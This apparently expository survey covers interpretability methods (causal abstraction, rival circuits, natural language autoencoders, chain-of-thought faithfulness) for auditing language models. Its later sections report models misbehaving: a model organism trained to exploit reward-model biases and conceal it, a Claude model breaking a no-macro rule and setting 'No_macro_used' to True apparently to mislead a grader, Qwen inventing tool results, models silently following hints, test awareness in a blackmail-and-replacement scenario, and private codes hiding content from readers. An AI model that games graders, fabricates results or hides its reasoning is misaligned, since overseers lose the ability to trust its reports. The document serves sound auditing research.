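A simplified version of their network takes inputs of 0 or 1. Two neurons handle the first pair, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two more do the same for the second pair. The later layers treat a pair as different if either of its neurons is active. On the base input (0,0,1,1), both pairs match, so the network outputs "yes". On the source input (0,1,0,0), the first pair differs, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. If we copy both values into the base run, the network treats the first pair as different and outputs "no". The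 algorithm also outputs "no" if we change its first result to "different". The network and the algorithm agree for every choice of base and source, so the accuracy is 100 percent.

Suppose someone claims that h₁ alone stores the result for the first pair. Copying only h₁ = 0 into the base run changes nothing, so the network still answers "yes" when the algorithm predicts "no". Over all 16 combinations of first pairs, the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction in 11, an accuracy of 69 percent. Without any copying, the accuracy would be 50 percent.

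Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It uses a map τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω, which translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i).

If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that accuracy below 100 percent indicates an approximate abstraction. Most explanations of real models are at best approximate, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a theory built on exact equivalence makes approximate explanations hard to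 reason about.

Trained networks rarely store each result in its own neurons. For a network trained on the task with the two pairs, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm, but found a match after rotating a layer's activation space. A method called distributed alignment search learns such rotations by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until interventions on the rotated activations have the effects expected from the algorithm.

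In causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers replace activations in ways that should make no difference if their explanation is right, and check whether the model still performs as well as before. If h₁ alone stored the result for the first pair, we could replace h₂ with its value on a random input without changing any answer. But on inputs that begin (0,1), this replacement would change the answer three times out of four.

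### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked the common assumption that only one explanation will pass such tests. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. A network could compute XOR as "x₁ or x₂, but not both", which requires the OR and the AND of the inputs, or as "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", which requires neither as an intermediate step.

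Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of components, and found 85 that still gave the right answer on all their test data. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can have several readings because its output is a number that we have to convert into 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.3 as 1, and AND if we count only values above 0.7. Both readings can remain valid as long as the rest of the circuit has a reading consistent with each.

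The researchers next started from algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches with an interchange accuracy of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on the network therefore could not determine which algorithm it used.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but did not bring them close to one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a single explanation either.

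These networks have only two inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could differ. A language model accepts far more inputs, which might rule out many rivals, but more rivals are also possible because it has far more components.

### Rival circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that non-uniqueness persists at larger scales, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Its proof assumes that the contributions of individual connections to an answer's score add up, at least approximately. The number of possible sets of connections grows exponentially with the number of connections, so different sets with nearly equal totals become unavoidable. A small difference in score leaves the model's answer unchanged.

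*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested the same question on groups of neurons, starting from an example in Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, but with 18 neurons removed it answers "Simba", which is only the first step of the reasoning. Yavuz used smaller models and similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

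Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model was not very confident initially, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. Statements such as "these 18 neurons produce the answer" can therefore mislead even when the intervention works.

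Comparison with random neurons may also be too easy a test. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that mattered when a small model chose between two possible capitals. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other countries made no difference. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model depended on them even though they stored nothing about the country. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

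The circuit that researchers find also depends on their test prompts and analysis methods. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular search method finds markedly different circuits when the prompts are paraphrased, and proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable analysis choices and concludes that circuit evidence does not hold up across them. It also cites work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so two different circuits can still describe the same mechanism.

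### Maps that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identified a deeper problem with causal abstraction. Before comparing a network with an algorithm, researchers transform the network's activations, and the definition doesn't restrict them to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as four further conditions hold:

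- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Each layer has a different activation for every input.
- At each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the steps of the algorithm in order.

Roughly, the transformation can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the transformation can identify the input and assign it whatever intermediate results the algorithm would have. When researchers swap one of these results and transform back, they get an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition ensures that such an activation exists. In the same way, a transformation could make the Dallas prompt fit an algorithm with no "Texas" step, because the match would come from the transformation and not from how the model computes its answer.

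Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In a small network for the task with the two pairs, linear maps matched the natural algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third. Flexible non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, and they reached over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models that the theorem doesn't cover. As with saliency maps and automatic feature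 labels, a method that gives good scores to untrained networks cannot show what training produced.

### Restrictions, predictions and pluralism

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. For the language task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had been trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no intermediate result that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences of symbols that way. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may contribute something the network doesn't compute.

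Researchers could also accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. If researchers only want to control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Geiger and colleagues accept that in a minimal sense a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains much. The comparison with physics also applies only to explanations that make the same predictions on every input. Two circuits that agree on the tested prompts may predict different behaviour on others, in which case at most one can be right.

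Geiger and colleagues put more weight on predictions about new inputs. If a child solves the task by comparing two relations, for example, the child should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows instead of faces. Testing on new inputs can also reveal maps that work like lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which intermediate variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

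This standard limits what the Dallas experiment can support. Yavuz's groups of neurons had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question, but roughly a tenth of the effect or less on other two-step questions. Researchers may therefore learn little from one prompt's circuit about how the model answers the next prompt. This doesn't refute the explanations of the original questions, since we would not expect neurons for Simba to help with the capital of France. But to claim that Haiku generally finds capitals by first identifying the state, researchers would have to predict the effects of the same kind of swap on many other cities before making the swaps.

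## Free text from activations: natural language autoencoders

A trained person can take an hour or two to understand the attribution graph for a single prompt. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs of English about any activation. These paragraphs can describe suspicions, plans and motives, even if researchers have found no component for them, but the descriptions are much harder to check than to produce.

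### Activation oracles

Researchers had already trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues named these models activation oracles. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, lists their training tasks, which all have known answers: questions about a hidden set of instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words before or after the activation. Once an oracle is trained, researchers can ask it new questions, such as whether the other model has detected that it is being tested.

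Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's real beliefs or goals, so an oracle has to generalise to them from easier questions. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle may guess "yes" because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In a test involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, and most of its training needs no known answers.

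### The round trip

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one of the prompt's tokens, and the verbaliser writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and computes a vector AR(z) of the same dimension as h.

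Training makes AR(z) as close to h as possible. The loss is the average squared distance between them,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

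FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.75, 0.25) for the first and (0.25, 0.75) for the second, the squared error is 0.125 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning because the error cannot be backpropagated through a choice of words. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

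Training was unstable when it began from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser had never received an activation from a later layer as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbaliser a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser therefore learned its style and vocabulary from guesses that Claude made from the text alone.

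Reinforcement learning could turn the verbaliser's English into a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. NLAs take a lot of compute to train and to use. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 high-end processors a day and a half. Each description can be up to about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation is impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

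### Why a false description can score well

The loss compares one vector with another and never compares a statement with a fact. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in all its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. More generally, let σ be any reversible way of rewriting texts. Then

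AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z),

so the FVE stays the same, but a person who reads σ(z) as ordinary English may learn something false.

The warm start and the penalty make a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely, because they keep the model's use of words close to Claude's use in its summaries. But those summaries describe texts, so they fix the meaning of words such as "cheese" much more firmly than the meaning of words about the model's own motives.

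Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLAs used a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not rely much on the exact wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that codes did develop in small synthetic settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor settled on false wording that the reconstruction depended on, and a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of it. Denamganaï also tested outside reconstructors, on two publicly released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser was no better than an outside one at distinguishing true accounts from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, it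 was better only when the accounts kept their original wording. Private codes are therefore a real possibility, but they do not explain most of the errors in these released NLAs.

The loss can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is zero, the same as the average of all four. The best single guess is therefore no closer on average than it was without the description. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", ruling out "up"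 helps. On three open models, Flow-NLA limited the growth of false claims during training, but it does not check claims against the text either.

### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions were connected to Claude's behaviour by editing them. For the couplet about the carrot, they took the description of the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

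Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description).

Adding a multiple of Δ to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, but some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which the researchers used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

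These results show that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into a direction that affects the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true. The reconstructor computes Δ from the two texts alone, so the same edit might have steered the model even if the verbaliser's description of the activation had been wrong. Adding a "mouse" direction could also make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

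A second edit avoided the last problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a function that rewarded even numbers and asked it for a random odd number. It almost always answered with an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. They took descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward function and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not insert the word "odd", so it did not simply promote the words of the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

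Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt that penalises even numbers. The activation might then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

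### A prediction about the training data

In the best evidence for NLAs, a description led researchers to something they could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, Claude replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

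They then examined five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Claude used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Because the references were so persistent, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data, perhaps because someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

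Anyone with access to the faulty examples can check this finding without trusting the NLA. The examples support the claim that the model had linked subtle features of English prompts to other languages, but they don't show that it "suspected" anything about the user's native language, although the NLA's descriptions implied it did.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and went back to that answer afterwards, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

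### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model organism, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

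The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the odd behaviours came from the model's knowledge of documented reward-model biases, not just notice the chocolate. According to Anthropic's post announcing the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

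The researchers did not train the NLA on the documents about the study, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the model organism, so they already had its knowledge of the study. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found, but it raised the success rate of auditors who could search all of the training data. It did not help auditors who could search only the part that contained the invented study, because they often found the documents almost immediately.

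Even with the NLA, at least 85 percent of the audits failed, so an unsuccessful audit is weak evidence of whether a model has a hidden motive. The successful audits show that descriptions can contain a correct explanation of unusual behaviour. The researchers could recognise it as correct because they knew the model's motive.

### How often the checkable claims are true

Many claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them against that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and check them. Roughly 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims that named entities and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical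 records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Their NLAs made false claims at a roughly constant rate throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76 to 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text before the activation. Their test could count a true claim about the model's thinking as unsupported, but many of the errors were inventions. For example, the Qwen NLA produced three other names for a performer whose real name the text gave as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

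The same descriptions were still useful for broad questions. A judge model that saw only the description classified properties of the text, such as topic or tense, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. Training made the descriptions more informative but less reliable in their details.

Dingeto's results suggest a reason. He changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the Qwen NLA, one at a time, and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2 percent of the changes made a clear difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be in the activation. But simple probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If an activation contains little more than the subject, a verbaliser that has learned to write detailed summaries has to supply the details itself.

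Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstructor's error was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was false. When they deleted claims one by one, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The reconstructor may be even less reliable on text that the verbaliser did not write. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to score labels for sparse autoencoder features, and nearly all the scores were very poor, though they suspected a flaw in their procedure.

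Repetition was a more practical guide. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Training can also penalise false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could refute. This substantially improved accuracy. When they used the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

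This reward neither favored nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. The extra training may therefore make the NLA look more trustworthy without improving the claims that matter most in an audit. It also makes the error rate on claims about the text less useful as a warning sign. A high rate used to be a reason to doubt the rest of the description, but a low rate after this training is not much of a reason to trust the rest.

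### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites an experiment showing that a high FVE can mean little. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. For one, they used the normal warm start, in which Claude summarised each text. For the other, they told Claude to write related nonsense in which every statement was false. When a text was about a Latin American textile craft, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

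After the warm start, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the other only 0.33. Both then received the same reinforcement learning on reconstruction. The researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim the NLAs made was true of the text.

| Warm start | Final FVE | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
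| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were false. Training on reconstruction barely corrected these claims and made the normal NLA less accurate.

Training did remove text that served no purpose. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The statement was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. But a false claim can be useful to the reconstructor if it varies with the text. If the verbaliser always wrote "baking" for texts about dogs and "dogs" for texts about baking, the reconstructor could learn which topic each word stood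 for.

The false descriptions were also partly true, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth as much text as Anthropic did. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, but its FVE was lower, at about 0.61. Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but these two give no reason to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

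### Identifying an activation and characterising it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction supports identifying claims, which pick out an internal state, but not characterising claims, which describe what the state does. In their example, a description identifies a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then characterises it as the model deciding to soften bad news.

The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, we could delete the second claim without affecting the score. We could also replace it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts. If the state softens bad news, suppressing that state should make the model blunter.

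Deleting claims one at a time does not answer this objection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the input text. They also found that deleting a false claim related to the text lowered the score more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this if the score measures closeness in activation space rather than truth.

Training can still favour true characterising claims, although the argument is right about what the score can prove. Suppose a model's activations differ depending on whether it is softening bad news or quoting an apology. A description that distinguishes the two cases will lead to better reconstructions, so training will reward it. But training would equally reward any other words that consistently marked the difference, such as "formal" and "informal". Whether the verbaliser uses the right words then depends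 on what it learned before reinforcement learning, and only separate tests can show whether it does.

### Tests with known answers

In a few cases, researchers can check more than the subject of a text. Bazzani and Mossing used texts for which they knew the writer's age group, native language or historical period. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess these facts, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The NLA apparently brought out information that the model had but did not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test would reveal less about a stronger model.

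They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing that it had done so. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. Only about 1 percent of descriptions from honest transcripts contained such phrases.

Every score on these tests rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but scores fell for recognising a text's historical period and for describing how the model had solved a maths problem.

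Denamganaï used harder comparisons. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then changed one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. A judge model had to choose the true account using only an NLA description. The baseline was the judge's score when it was given a description of a different conversation. The correct description closed 12 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Giving the judge the transcript instead closed over 90 percent. The judge did much better with the descriptions when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the descriptions identified the conversation but contained little of the detail needed to tell true claims from false ones.

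The test most relevant to Šekrst and Geld's argument concerned what caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint followed by a matching answer, so readers cannot easily tell them apart.

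A linear probe could find the difference in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and none of the judges who read Qwen's descriptions gained more than 8 percent. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and their improvements to NLAs did not raise the score. These are small models, and Denamganaï used only one activation for each answer, so a larger NLA might do better. But this was a characterising claim with a known answer, and the descriptions left out information that was in the activation.

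### Unspoken awareness of being in a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves unusually well. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and learns a secret it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

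Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what Claude believed, so they changed conditions that should make Claude more or less likely to suspect a test. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and another model judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if the judge found at least one such description. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

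Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Of the 16 evaluations in the study, 10 had a rate above 5 percent, and in 7 of those Claude never mentioned being in a test.

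Next, the researchers steered Claude with a vector. They computed it from the difference between prompts stating that Claude was in a test and matched prompts without that statement. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it.

They also rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, they turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

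All three results fit the claim that Claude suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would also fit a state that represented artificial prompts, the format of benchmarks or anything else that differed between the conditions. This objection is strong against the first and third comparisons, which changed the prompts, and weaker against steering, which did not. But a steering vector made from prompts about testing may represent the subject of testing rather than the belief "I am in a test". The NLA measure confused the two at least twice. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

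The measure also missed cases in which Claude said it suspected a test. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response. Even the descriptions of tokens next to Claude's statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is in a test.

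### Hypotheses that nobody can test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and look for support from other methods, rather than taking a good reconstruction as proof. This worked for the Russian replies because the hypothesis led to a prediction about the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful where people most need it. For deception and hidden goals, the only known answers are those researchers planted in model organisms, and a model in ordinary use has no planted answer.

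In one transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, the instructions ruled out macros (short scripts that automate a task). The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA descriptions presented this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Readers can confirm from the transcript that the model broke the rule and that the variable's value was wrong, but not whether the model set it to mislead a grader.

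A deceptive model might lie if asked to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA's explanations may be more honest, because training rewards the verbaliser for capturing the activation as completely as possible. Šekrst and Geld answer that even a complete description may identify the state without correctly describing its purpose. They propose editing individual claims in the description and steering the model with the result, which could test some claims about purpose.

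An untested claim of this kind can still give investigators a reason to read a transcript more closely, search the training data or run new experiments. They can also make a narrower claim that they can support, such as that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. The absence of a suspicious description is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. In the hint test, the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned a hint that had changed the answer, so investigators cannot conclude that a model lacks a motive because an NLA's descriptions don't mention it.

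## A model's own written reasoning as an explanation

Most current language models write some text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" and then answer "Austin". A chain of thought is free text, like an NLA's description, but it needs no second network because the model writes it during the run that produces the answer. According to Šekrst and Geld, a problem with both formats is that people treat text that training has paired with a process as a report on that process.

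### Working and commentary

A chain of thought may be part of the computation that produces the answer. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it outputs a token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer and the calculation can continue. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that any long enough series of steps must pass through the written text at some point, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

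The written reasoning may also have had no effect on the answer, if the answer was already determined before the model wrote anything. Researchers can test for this by editing the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether Claude models changed their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the answers depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

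Even if a model's computation depends on the text it writes, that text might not mean what it appears to, since the model could in principle use ordinary words as a code. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this by default, because they learn in pretraining to use words much as people do.

### The hint experiments

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to prompts and found that the hints changed models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that, because the prompts differed only in the hint and the reasoning left the hint out, something other than the written reasoning must have affected the answer.

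In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often models mention a hint that changed their answer. By Young's account, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Even when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

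Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

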